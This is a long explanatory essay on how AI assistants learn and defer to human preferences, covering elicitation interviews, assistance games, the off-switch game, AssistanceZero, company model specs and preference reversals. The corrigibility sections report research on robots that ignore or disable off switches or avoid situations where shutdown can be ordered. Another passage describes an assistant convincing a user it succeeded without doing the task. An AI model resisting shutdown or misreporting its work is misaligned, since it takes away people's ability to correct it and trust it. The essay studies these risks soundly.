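An interviewer's wording can suggest an answer. In a transcript from *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, the model asked a participant about the role of "societal systems and structures" in creating situations where someone might feel compelled to steal bread. This wording implies that they play a role. An open model, Mixtral, was worse at changing the subject. It was still asking one user about post-apocalyptic fiction more than ten turns after she mentioned it. When she said she would rather talk about running,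 it asked about running as preparation for a post-apocalyptic world.

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* includes a check for this kind of influence. For each test case, the researchers compared how many people said yes after an interview with how many said yes after writing a prompt, and found no sign of a shift. This is somewhat reassuring, but because the check compares group totals, it would miss an effect that pushed some people towards yes and about as many towards no. It also covers only five minutes of questioning, on subjects where the answer didn't affect the model.

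The main remedy for user fatigue is to end the interview early. GATE's predictions improved quickly and then levelled off, so a shorter interview might lose little accuracy. Yes-or-no questions also take less effort, though they did not always elicit as much as open-ended ones. These results don't show how many questions a particular person will put up with, so an assistant may also need to learn her preferences about being asked.

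An answer can also sound more settled than it is. The participant who accepted only .com and co.uk addresses had stated a clear rule, but a transcript doesn't show whether such a rule is a firm conviction. A newer model doesn't necessarily handle this better. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the same transcripts, it was more easily misled by stray answers than GPT-4, and open-ended questions fell behind on the email task.

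Agreement with people's later judgments may also overstate how settled those judgments were. Participants could reread their interview while judging the test cases, and some may have tried to stay consistent with it. The researchers told them to follow their intuition if it differed, but couldn't verify that they did.

One response is to ask about concrete cases instead of general rules. On the email task, asking about invented cases was the only interview style that did significantly better than asking nothing. Someone who has just said that an address must end in .com or .co.uk can notice her mistake when she sees an ordinary .edu address. An assistant could likewise show the nurse two opening paragraphs instead of asking how confident she wants to sound. But if she makes up her mind only by comparing them, the paragraphs have helped to form her preference.

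## Assistance games: acting while unsure what the person wants

In the interview methods, the assistant learns what a person wants before it starts to help her, but she also reveals what she wants during the work. The nurse does so when she deletes a paragraph or stops the assistant from sending her application. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, thinks a machine should pursue the person's goal, start out unsure what that goal is, and treat what she does as evidence about it. In 2016 he led a group of academics in founding the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where researchers formulated this view mathematically.

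Russell argues against the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective, because people often state their objectives wrongly. His textbook describes a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward for each bit of dirt it cleans up. Its best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. If that reward is the robot's fixed objective, its owner's protests are just an obstacle to earning it.

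### One reward that only the human knows

An assistance game is a formal model in which a person and a machine pursue the person's goal, which the machine does not know at the start. The best-known version comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, usually shortened to CIRL. It has these parts:

- a set of states of the world, and a set of actions for each of the two players, the human and the robot
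- a rule giving the probability of each next state after the two players act
- a parameter θ that describes what the human wants, and a reward R(state, human's action, robot's action; θ)
- a prior probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count

At the start, only the human learns θ. On every turn, both players act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. The best pair of strategies has the highest expected total reward.

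The robot's reward depends on θ, so it gains from any action that reveals θ in time to change what it does next. If a question would reveal θ with little effort, asking is part of the best strategy. If the human is about to show what she wants anyway, the robot does better to watch. If a mistake would be serious and she can prevent it, the robot should wait for her. All three behaviors follow from the game's definition, so the designer doesn't need to write a separate rule for each.

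The human also has a reason to teach. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from her behavior, assuming that she acts as if she were alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show why this assumption fails. The human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she acted as if she were alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that she prefers paperclips and make 90 more, for a total of 47.84. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 at first, but the robot can infer that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, for a total of 51.

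Calculating the best strategies is difficult. The CIRL paper proves that the problem reduces to one decision-maker acting with incomplete information, and that the robot needs to track only the current state and its probabilities for θ, but the number of possible strategies still grows very quickly with the number of possible goals. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cuts the complexity by an exponential factor and removes the need to assume a perfectly rational human. In the paper's larger problems, too, the human taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

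### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), from the same Berkeley group, uses a much smaller game to study whether a robot would let a person stop it. The robot has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. It can also switch itself off, which is worth zero.

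Suppose the assistant has finished the nurse's application and could submit it. Submitting is worth +40 to her if she wants the job, which has a probability of 0.6, and −60 if she doesn't. Submitting at once is therefore worth 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0. If the assistant waits and she never makes mistakes, she allows the good submission and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 40 = 24. If she makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, it is worth:

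0.6 × 0.8 × 40 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 60 = 14.4

Waiting is still the best option by a wide margin. But suppose the assistant is 99% sure that she wants the job:

| | 60% sure she wants it | 99% sure she wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Submit at once | 0 | 39.0 |
| Wait for someone who is never wrong | 24 | 39.6 |
| Wait for someone who is wrong 20% of the time | 14.4 | 31.6 |

At 99%, the assistant should submit without waiting, because it calculates that her mistakes would do more harm than its own. With these numbers, the switch from waiting to submitting comes at 86%. If she were wrong only 5% of the time, it would come at 97%.

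Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational human, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. They also prove that a robot certain of her preferences has reason to wait only if she is perfectly rational. Waiting helps only if her decision depends on what the action is worth to her. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would never be better than the robot's best choice between acting and switching itself off.

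The flat 20% error rate is a simplification. The paper uses the Bradley–Terry rule, under which mistakes are less likely when more is at stake. Someone who wrongly blocks a +40 action 20% of the time would wrongly allow a −60 action only 11% of the time, which raises the value of waiting from 14.4 to 16.5.

### When deference ends

A machine can be right to stop deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But the machine makes this judgment from its own probabilities, which may be wrong. If the assistant calculates a probability of 99% when the true figure is 60%, it submits the application because it calculates an expected value of 39. At the true probability, submitting is worth 0 on average and waiting is worth 14.4.

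*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can cause this. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal odds. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the code turns the −50 into +54. The faulty robot then calculates that the risky action is better whatever the human wants, so no instruction from her can change its choice. She loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, and can never gain more than 2, so she would be better off without the robot.

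Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot also calculates that ignoring the switch is better. Carey then forces the robot to obey a shutdown command. This raises the human's expected reward to 0.9, but no longer does so once he gives the robot a way to avoid situations in which she can issue the command. He also tries compensating the robot for the reward it loses by shutting down. This works if the robot gets slightly less reward from avoiding the switch than from accepting it, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial benefit.

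He concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be small and simple enough for people to verify, and should work even when the rest of the system is wrong. He thinks such a system could probably be described within CIRL, so he objects only to relying on uncertainty alone. He seems right about that, because the theorem doesn't cover cases where the designers have made a mistake, which is when an off switch is most useful.

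One reply is to keep the machine uncertain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfect, the robot must be uncertain if it is to leave its off switch alone, and warns against machine learning models that don't account for uncertainty. But uncertainty may not be sufficient, since a model can be uncertain about many things and still leave out the one that matters. Another reply is to stop relying on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds deference into what the agent values, and proves that a small set of such values is enough in a version of the off-switch game.

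Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, keep the uncertainty but change how the robot interprets people. In their example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. The shape the human wants requires the next block to go at the side, while the other shape allows it at the side or on top. Suppose the robot starts out 80% sure of the wrong shape and she places a block at the side. A robot that learns in the ordinary way is still 67% sure of the wrong shape and goes on to build it. If it starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, nothing she does can stop it. A robot that expects her to teach it infers that she wants the first shape, because she would have put the block on top to make clear that she wanted the other. In the class of games they study, this lets her correct the robot whatever it believed at first, provided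 the shape she wants is among its hypotheses.

A machine can also stop deferring when nobody has made an error. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) gave the machine information that the human lacks, and found that the best strategy sometimes involves avoiding shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. Letting the two communicate a limited amount can make the machine defer less. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that an agent that can get the information the human would provide from another source may prefer to disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. An assistant that can predict the nurse's answer from her old messages has less reason to ask her, so the theory protects her say over the application only as long as her answer gives the assistant new information.

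### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) solved one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In this game, a person and an assistant build a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person can see the plan. Both gain a point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose one for each mistake.

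The team first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might earn more reward by keeping the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. Like AlphaZero, it uses a neural network to suggest actions and estimate how well the game will go. Its network also predicts which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. The search uses these predictions to compare plans. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, compared with 7%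 for the best version of PPO.

Training also required a realistic simulated person. The researchers recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and compared eight models of their behaviour. Models that simply maximised reward built much faster than people did and were bad at predicting people's actions. Models that only imitated people built too slowly. The best model combined imitation with planning and finished 75% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people.

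The team then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on common ways of training language models. One predicted what the person would do next, like a code autocomplete tool, and the other was further trained to imitate an expert helper. In a separate study, 16 people each built the same house several times, once alone and once with each of three helpers, in random order, and rated the helpers from 1 to 5:

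| Helper | Share of house built by helper (simulation) | Actions by simulated person | Helpfulness rated by real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 2.3% | 240 | not tested |
| Imitation of an expert | 2.9% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Human expert | not tested | not tested | 4.0 |

Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it handled corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the other wrong ones.

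This is good evidence that assistance games can work at a larger scale, but weaker evidence that they beat RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test a full RLHF assistant, because RLHF compares single responses and it is hard to judge whether one step left is better than one step up. The imitation assistant also had very little expert data to learn from.

### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch a version of assistance games for language models. The actions are messages, and the hidden goal is a written task description. One model plays the user, and another judges at the end whether the assistant completed the task. Because the judge sees the description, an assistant that convinced the user it had succeeded without completing the task would still score badly. RLHF lacks this protection because its reward is based on people's approval.

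*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to language models without any training. Its system, REVOIR, lists several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then estimates each possible question's value of information by simulating the user's answers, subtracts a penalty for the time the user would spend answering, and asks only if the result is better than acting now.

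On simulated cooking tasks where users had hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. On ambiguous factual questions, a version of REVOIR that maximised information gain gave nearly as good answers but asked more questions, which supports using the value of information instead.

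REVOIR also adapted when users could correct an answer afterwards. It asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, including corrections, while the other methods needed more. Giving a model more time to reason didn't have this effect. Reasoning models generally asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased. These results all come from simulated users, and REVOIR looks only one exchange ahead.

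Training can also reward a model for finding out what the user values. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model this way with two kinds of simulated user. The patient kind answers questions for a fixed number of rounds, while the impatient kind may stop at any time. The researchers expected the impatient kind to teach the model to ask its most valuable questions first.

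### Does the human know the reward?

In all of these games, the human knows what she wants. In CIRL, she knows θ before the first move, and θ never changes. The Minecraft players saw a transparent blueprint of the finished house, and REVOIR's simulated users had their preferences written into their prompts. The off-switch game assumes that her decisions follow her utility function, with some errors, even if she can't write it down.

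If the nurse hasn't decided whether she wants to be a ward manager, the assistant has no fixed θ to find. She might approve the application on Monday and withdraw it on Tuesday, and the assistant would have to treat one of those decisions as a mistake. It might become more confident about what she "really" wants, and so defer to her less, while she is still deciding. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for allowing incomplete preferences, in which a person ranks neither of two options above the other. That would describe the nurse better while she is torn between the two jobs, but an assistant that helps her write the application may also affect which job she comes to prefer.

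## What human-centred research programmes want AI to be

Researchers who call their work human-centred don't all mean the same thing by the term. Those at the Center for Human-Compatible AI define help as whatever raises the person's reward, a definition that works best when the person already knows what they want. Others start with how much control the person has over the machine, or what the person learns from using it. Researchers have made very uneven progress in measuring these goals.

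### Control and automation as separate dimensions

Engineers have long ranked automation on a single scale, on which more automation always means less human control. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank listed ten levels. At level 1, the person does everything. At level 5, the computer carries out a suggestion if the person approves it, and at level 6 it acts unless they veto the suggestion within a limited time. At level 10, the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

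Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers don't have to accept this trade-off. He uses one axis for how much the computer does automatically and another for how much the person controls. He illustrates the four combinations with devices that give patients pain relief:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| Low human control | A drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine | Software chooses the dose from sensor readings and the time of day |
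| High human control | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, within fixed limits | The patient squeezes a trigger, and software sets a safe dose and explains the limits |

The design at the bottom right uses sensors and machine learning. The patient still decides when to ask for relief, but she can't give herself an overdose. Shneiderman considers both too much human control and too much automation dangerous.

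A phone camera fits his argument well. Its software adjusts the focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands, while the screen shows the user the picture she is about to take. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, she can tap on the person. The software makes dozens of adjustments for her, but she can still reject the result before she presses the button.

Shneiderman argues that a system can combine high automation with high human control, and that this is often, but not always, the best design. He accepts that high automation and low human control are right for an airbag, which has to inflate before anyone could approve it, and says that such devices need extensive testing and monitoring instead.

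A writing assistant is harder to place on Shneiderman's two dimensions, control and automation. He describes spell checking as carefully designed to preserve user control, but *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review that presents his framework, rates a word processor with a spell-checker low on both dimensions. Both views are defensible, because the user can refuse every correction, but the corrections cover only a small part of the writing. Shneiderman says researchers still need to develop objective measures of the two dimensions.

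The same review classes a fully autonomous "auto-pilot" for writing as high automation and low control. An assistant that drafts the nurse's letter and lets her edit it seems better, because it meets several of the design principles Shneiderman recommends: she can see the text, change it in small steps and undo each change. But she can't check a letter at a glance, as she can a photograph, because she has to read every claim and compare it with what she knows. If she only skims the letter, she isn't using the control she has. High automation and high control therefore seem easiest to combine when the person can check the result quickly.

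She also has to know what the automation is doing. Shneiderman cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers left an automatic flight-control system out of the user manual and did not train pilots to override it. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) lists high automation with low human control among the framework's warning signs. The nurse faces much the same problem, with far less at stake, when an assistant softens her letter because of a stored note she has never seen.

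### When better predictions don't help

Harvard's Center for Human-Driven AI Research and Methods (CHARM) is more concerned with how a tool affects the person using it. Its researchers ask whether the tool completed the task, but also "Did the person leave stronger after using it?"

One of its founders, the computer scientist Krzysztof Gajos, explains the reason with an example in the Harvard Gazette's *How to reject mediocrity*. He and another founder, Finale Doshi-Velez, wanted to help doctors prescribe antidepressants to patients for whom several drugs had failed. Doshi-Velez had built a machine-learning system that suggested drugs, and the team worked on how to explain its suggestions, but the doctors' choices didn't become more accurate. Over time, the doctors realised that the tool was distracting them from the patient. They thought the patient's understanding of the options and commitment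 to the treatment mattered more than finding a slightly more effective drug. The researchers concluded that they should instead help doctor and patient discuss the most promising drugs, their side effects and the patient's preferences.

This conversation elicits preferences, but it also has value beyond the information it produces. An algorithm might need only three well-chosen questions to learn which side effects a patient would tolerate, yet leave her less committed to the treatment than a longer talk with her doctor would. Expected information gain doesn't measure that difference in commitment. However, Gajos reports no results for the redesigned approach, so his example is better evidence against the original goal than for the new one.

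A third founder, Elena Glassman, has built a writing tool for academics that doesn't generate text. A writer can ask for 25 or more comparable sentences from papers aimed at the same audience, and the tool displays them so that common and unusual ways of making the point stand out. In the Harvard Gazette interview, Glassman argues that people who edit a generated draft may not notice where it misrepresents their work, and may settle for an average way of explaining it. She also thinks struggling to put ideas into words changes the writer.

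On Shneiderman's axes, this tool gives the writer high control, and the software does a lot of searching and sorting but none of the composing. A nurse with a job application due tonight may reasonably prefer to have AI write a draft. Glassman accepts that people can ask Claude to write the section, and says she wants them to have the choice to build their own abilities when they care about the work. That avoids forcing lessons on anyone, but it relies on people noticing when the slower tool would benefit them.

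CHARM asks whether people leave stronger but doesn't say how to measure this. "Stronger" could mean that they feel more confident, do better work with the tool, or do better work without it, and a tool could improve one of these while making another worse.

### Changing people as well as machines

In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) think alignment research has neglected how users change as they work with an AI assistant. They searched 34,213 publications from January 2019 to January 2024, selected 411, and had 13 researchers classify them. Alignment usually means getting an AI system to act on human goals or values. Shen and colleagues add a second direction, "aligning humans to AI", which covers how people learn to understand, criticise and work with these systems, and how individuals and society adapt to them.

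They also found that researchers often use different names for the goal of alignment as if they meant the same thing. The review distinguishes six goals, which would lead an assistant to treat the nurse quite differently:

| Goal | The assistant does what... | Example with the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | she tells it to do | It makes the letter "sound better" |
| Intentions | she means it to do | It makes the letter warmer, which is what she meant |
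| Revealed preferences | her behaviour shows she prefers | It writes a short letter because she usually keeps the short drafts |
| Informed preferences | she would want if she were rational and informed | It allows for what she would want if she knew how much of the job is budgets |
| Interests | is objectively best for her | It steers her towards the job that would suit her better |
| Values | people morally ought to do, as individuals or society define it | It won't exaggerate her experience |

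An assistant that follows a user's instructions leaves her in charge but may help her do something she regrets, while one that serves her interests may overrule her. Shen and colleagues choose values as the goal, but report that the values researchers study are often ambiguous and inconsistent. Even their own list of 69 values puts choosing one's own goals under "self-direction" but autonomy and agency under the "human-likeness" of AI tools.

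Their case for the second direction rests partly on earlier experiments. In one, explanations that AI developers considered effective did not help people detect an AI system's errors. In another, AI assistance changed how people wrote, how well they wrote, and how they saw their own writing. An assistant fitted only once to a person's habits may therefore suit her less well after she has used it for a while.

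"Adapting" can be good or bad for the person. A nurse who has learned to spot when the assistant exaggerates has adapted to it, and so has one who has stopped expecting her letters to sound like her, but only the first has become better at correcting it. Shen and colleagues include criticism of AI in their definition, so they clearly don't want people simply to give way. A measure of adaptation would still have to distinguish between these two kinds.

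Measuring only how well the person and the assistant perform as a team also wouldn't show whether the person was still directing the work, because the team's results can improve while she contributes less and less.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

AI companies have to turn such aims into instructions and training. In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), Anthropic asks its model Claude to consider what a user is asking for, her deeper goal, the standards she hasn't mentioned, her right to make decisions about her own life, and her wellbeing. Claude may voice concerns about how she wants a bug fixed, but should try to fix it her way.

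Anthropic doesn't want Claude to encourage excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in the user's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if it is the kind the user would "endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but that changes if she has said she wants to improve. By this standard, Claude should usually just write the nurse's letter, unless she has said she wants to get better at applications or there are other signs that relying on Claude is bad for her.

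This standard resembles the "informed preferences" in the table, and nobody can directly observe what she would endorse on reflection. A researcher could ask her months later, but by then her habits might have influenced her answer. Anthropic also tells Claude to consider her long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, which leaves much of the balance to Claude's judgment. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude restrict what users can change, so her control also depends on whose product she uses.

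OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) describes the assistant as a tool for empowering users and developers. The company aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. They should follow a "chain of command", which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, because the company values human autonomy and doesn't want to decide what is moral for everyone. Users can change many defaults, such as the assistant's tone, but changing others, including truthfulness, requires an explicit instruction.

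On long-term interest, OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This rules out keeping the nurse chatting to raise usage figures, but someone still has to decide when chatting benefits her.

For an ordinary letter, the two approaches would probably produce similar results. They differ more when her request is clear but may be bad for her. Anthropic asks the model to weigh her wellbeing alongside her autonomy, while OpenAI relies more on who gave the instruction and whether a higher rule forbids it. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended, so these documents are better evidence of the companies' intentions than of how the models treat users.

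### What researchers have measured

Some of this work defines user agency without testing it. In *Toward a Unified Framework for Collaborative Design of Human-AI Interaction*, Bhatt and Mayer (2026) define it as the ability to accept, reject or modify an AI's suggestion at any time. A developer could check whether a product allows all three. But Bhatt and Mayer state that they have not built a working system or run a user study, so they can't yet say whether people would use these options well.

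OpenAI has released a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. It reports that its models have broadly improved over time, though a small part of the difference is because it judged older models by newer rules. These tests measure whether a model follows the company's policy, but a model could pass them all while its users became less able to work without it.

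In October 2026, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) described a study it had supported of a quarter of a million anonymised conversations with Claude. Diyi Yang and her team used an Anthropic analysis tool to examine how much the work mattered, how active people were, and where the collaboration involved "friction", which can be a helpful challenge or a breakdown.

The team rated 56% of the collaborations as at least "consequential". About half involved friction, and users tried to recover in almost 80% of the cases where it was negative. Conversations about high-stakes work were nearly twice as long as those about mundane tasks. In two-thirds of interactions, people asked the AI to explain something, not just to produce content. Yang concludes that the vast majority of users don't treat AI as a "free lunch".

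This is good evidence against the idea that people passively accept whatever Claude gives them. It is weaker evidence that they stay in charge, since a long conversation might mean that someone is thinking hard or that the assistant keeps misunderstanding her. An attempt to recover may also fail. Someone who is actively involved can also look passive in the transcript, such as a nurse who takes the first draft and carefully rewrites it in her own document. Researchers would have to follow people after the conversation to learn whether they became more capable.

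The Stanford team also calls the assistant a collaborator, but Shneiderman rejects that description. He thinks designers should treat computers as tools and keep responsibility clearly with people. The disagreement matters most when something goes wrong. If the assistant exaggerates the nurse's experience and she sends the letter, it is still her application, whether people call the assistant a collaborator or a tool.

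### Is "human-centred" too loose to guide training?

Training needs a way to score what a model does, and the term "human-centred" doesn't provide one. Suppose an assistant can either write a nurse a finished letter or show her examples and ask her to write the opening. A team that values saving her time would prefer the first response, and a team that values her skills might prefer the second. Both teams could call their assistant human-centred, even though they would train it to respond differently.

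OpenAI makes a similar argument against telling a model only to "be helpful and safe". People disagree about what this requires, and a more intelligent model can't settle the disagreement by working out the right answer. Without more specific instructions, the model would make those choices and the public would have nothing concrete to dispute. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, criticise Anthropic for leaving ethical terms undefined and recommend basing them on human rights law. That could make some limits clearer, but it probably wouldn't settle whether a model should write the nurse's letter or teach her to write it.

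The best reply is that developers can use a broad aim to guide training, without scoring models on it directly, by turning it into examples. OpenAI pairs difficult requests with a response that follows its policy and one that breaks it. When a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the acceptable response provides the plan, and the unacceptable one begins by asking the user to justify the business ethically. Raters can apply this distinction without a complete theory of autonomy, and RLHF already relies on this ability.

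Anthropic also argues that training a model on precise rules can teach it the wrong lesson. A model trained to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping. The company therefore generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, though it admits this makes the model's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate.

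This reply is convincing about respect for a user's decisions, because a rater can see when an assistant lectures someone instead of writing the plan she asked for. It is less convincing about dependence and the user's long-term interests. A rater comparing two letters can't see whether the nurse will be able to write her next application alone, so the label would record only the rater's guess.

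## Preferences that form during the work

A nurse torn between two jobs may have no settled preference for an assistant to find. She may form one only while choosing or working, and this is called a constructed preference. Psychologists have seen something similar in much simpler decisions, where people had all the facts in front of them. Much of the early evidence comes from gambling experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic.

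### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets such as these:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

On average, the safe bet pays $3.95 and the long shot $3.94. The students said which bet they would rather play in each of six pairs. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

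A student who has one underlying value for each bet should put the higher price on the bet he chooses. But when students had chosen the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 83% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 did this every time they chose the safe bet. When they had chosen the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time. Carelessness would have produced more of these opposite cases. The students also rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later contradicted them.

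Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that the two questions make people think differently. A price is a sum of money, so people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually not far enough. On average, the students priced the long shots $3.56 above what they were worth and the safe bets 7 cents below. When choosing between two bets, people have no such starting figure and pay more attention to the odds.

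The effect was weaker when people named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would sell it for. Their prices then contradicted a choice of the safe bet about half the time. In a third experiment, 14 men played the bets for real money after long instructions and reminders of their earlier answers, and 11 still reversed their preference at least once.

The experimenters then tried to talk 11 of the men out of it. In one interview transcript, a student had chosen the safe bet three times, but his final prices were 550 points for the long shot and 400 for the safe bet. At those prices, he should be willing to buy the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and sell that for 400. He would then own neither bet and be 150 points poorer, and the experimenter could repeat the trades. Six of the men changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did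 after hearing about this trick, which economists call a money pump. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, by Lichtenstein and Slovic, reports the same pattern among customers of a Las Vegas casino. Economists were sceptical at first, but their own experiments corroborated it, according to Seidl's *Preference Reversal* (2002). Collins and James (2015) report that the pattern held up under the variations the economists Grether and Plott tried in 1979, though a 1996 experiment made it less common. Half a century after the original experiment, Loomes and Li say that researchers have replicated the pattern many times and that the opposite reversal is relatively rare.

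The pattern is well established, but its cause is less certain. One of the four explanations Seidl lists is that people misprice bets, in which case someone could have a stable preference that the pricing question measures badly. The experimenters also matched the bets in each pair closely, so that either choice was reasonable. If the long shot paid $1,600, nearly everyone would presumably both choose it and price it higher. The experiments are strong evidence that people don't answer every question by consulting the same stored ranking, but weaker evidence that they have no ranking at all.

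That is still a problem for an assistant that learns by asking. If it asks the nurse to choose between two jobs, she might pick the one with regular hours. If it asks what salary would make her accept each job, she may think more about money and rank them the other way round. An assistant that treats one of these answers as a mistake, as the Bayesian methods do, would learn a ranking that depends on how it asked.

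### The Fantasia argument

Someone who asks an AI assistant for an essay may not have decided what it is about. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a group at MIT, argues that this is normal and that assistants handle it badly. The title refers to the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to do his chores and falls asleep, while the broom keeps fetching water until the room floods.

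Jo and colleagues start from the premise that people begin a complex task with an abstract aim and make it concrete as they go, for example by brainstorming before they write. They cite research in which people wrote vague prompts and used the assistant to explore. Planning takes effort, and people tend to prefer a quick result. They also misjudge what the assistant can do, so some expect it to guess goals they haven't mentioned. Much of what people want is also tacit, meaning they sense it intuitively but can't put it into words.

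The next premise is that assistants treat the prompt as a full specification. Jo and colleagues blame this on training that aims for a good single reply and on product design. A text box encourages one-shot requests, and subscribers feel that another prompt is free.

They conclude that the user loses the steps in which their aim would have formed. The assistant chooses the structure, tone and content, and the user either spends longer revising the result or settles for something worse.

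This conclusion is less well supported than the premises, because a full draft can also help someone work out what they want. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. One draft is too emotional and the next too distant, and from the contrast the user realises that the essay should be restrained but still revealing. It took several turns, but the drafts helped the user form a preference, which Jo and colleagues fear drafts prevent. Whether a polished draft ends a person's thinking or starts it probably depends on how ready they are to reject it.

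### Three failures and how to measure them

Jo and colleagues call one failure premature execution, in which the assistant carries out a request before the person has worked out what they want. They propose to score it by adding up, over the turns of a conversation:

commitment × (1 − clarity) × later revision

Commitment is how firmly the assistant settles on one version, and clarity is how well the person knows what they want. Both range from 0 to 1. Suppose the assistant commits fully to a draft that the nurse then spends 30 minutes revising. If her clarity was 0.2, the score is 24. If it was 0.9, the score is only 3, because most of the revision had little to do with her not knowing what she wanted.

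False satisfaction means that the result pleases the person at the time but doesn't serve their longer-term goals. The measure is the drop in their satisfaction between the end of the conversation and some later date, though developers rarely have the later rating. If the nurse gives her essay 9 out of 10 tonight and 5 next month, the score is 4.

In anchoring, an early suggestion shapes the person's later ideas. Jo and colleagues propose to measure this by how similar the final text is to the assistant's outputs, with a weight for each turn. But someone who knew exactly what she wanted and got it in the first draft would also score highly. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to know what she would have written without the suggestion.

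### One essay, three assistants

Suppose the nurse is applying for a leadership course that asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, and she types only that.

An ordinary assistant writes 600 words about a night shift on which the user learned to ask for help. The draft reads well, and she corrects the name of the ward. But the assistant chose the lesson, and she never considered whether it was the one that mattered to her.

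An assistant trained to ask questions might start by asking the user about the length, the tone and the lesson she has in mind. She knows the word limit but isn't sure about the tone or the lesson, so the assistant still has to guess those.

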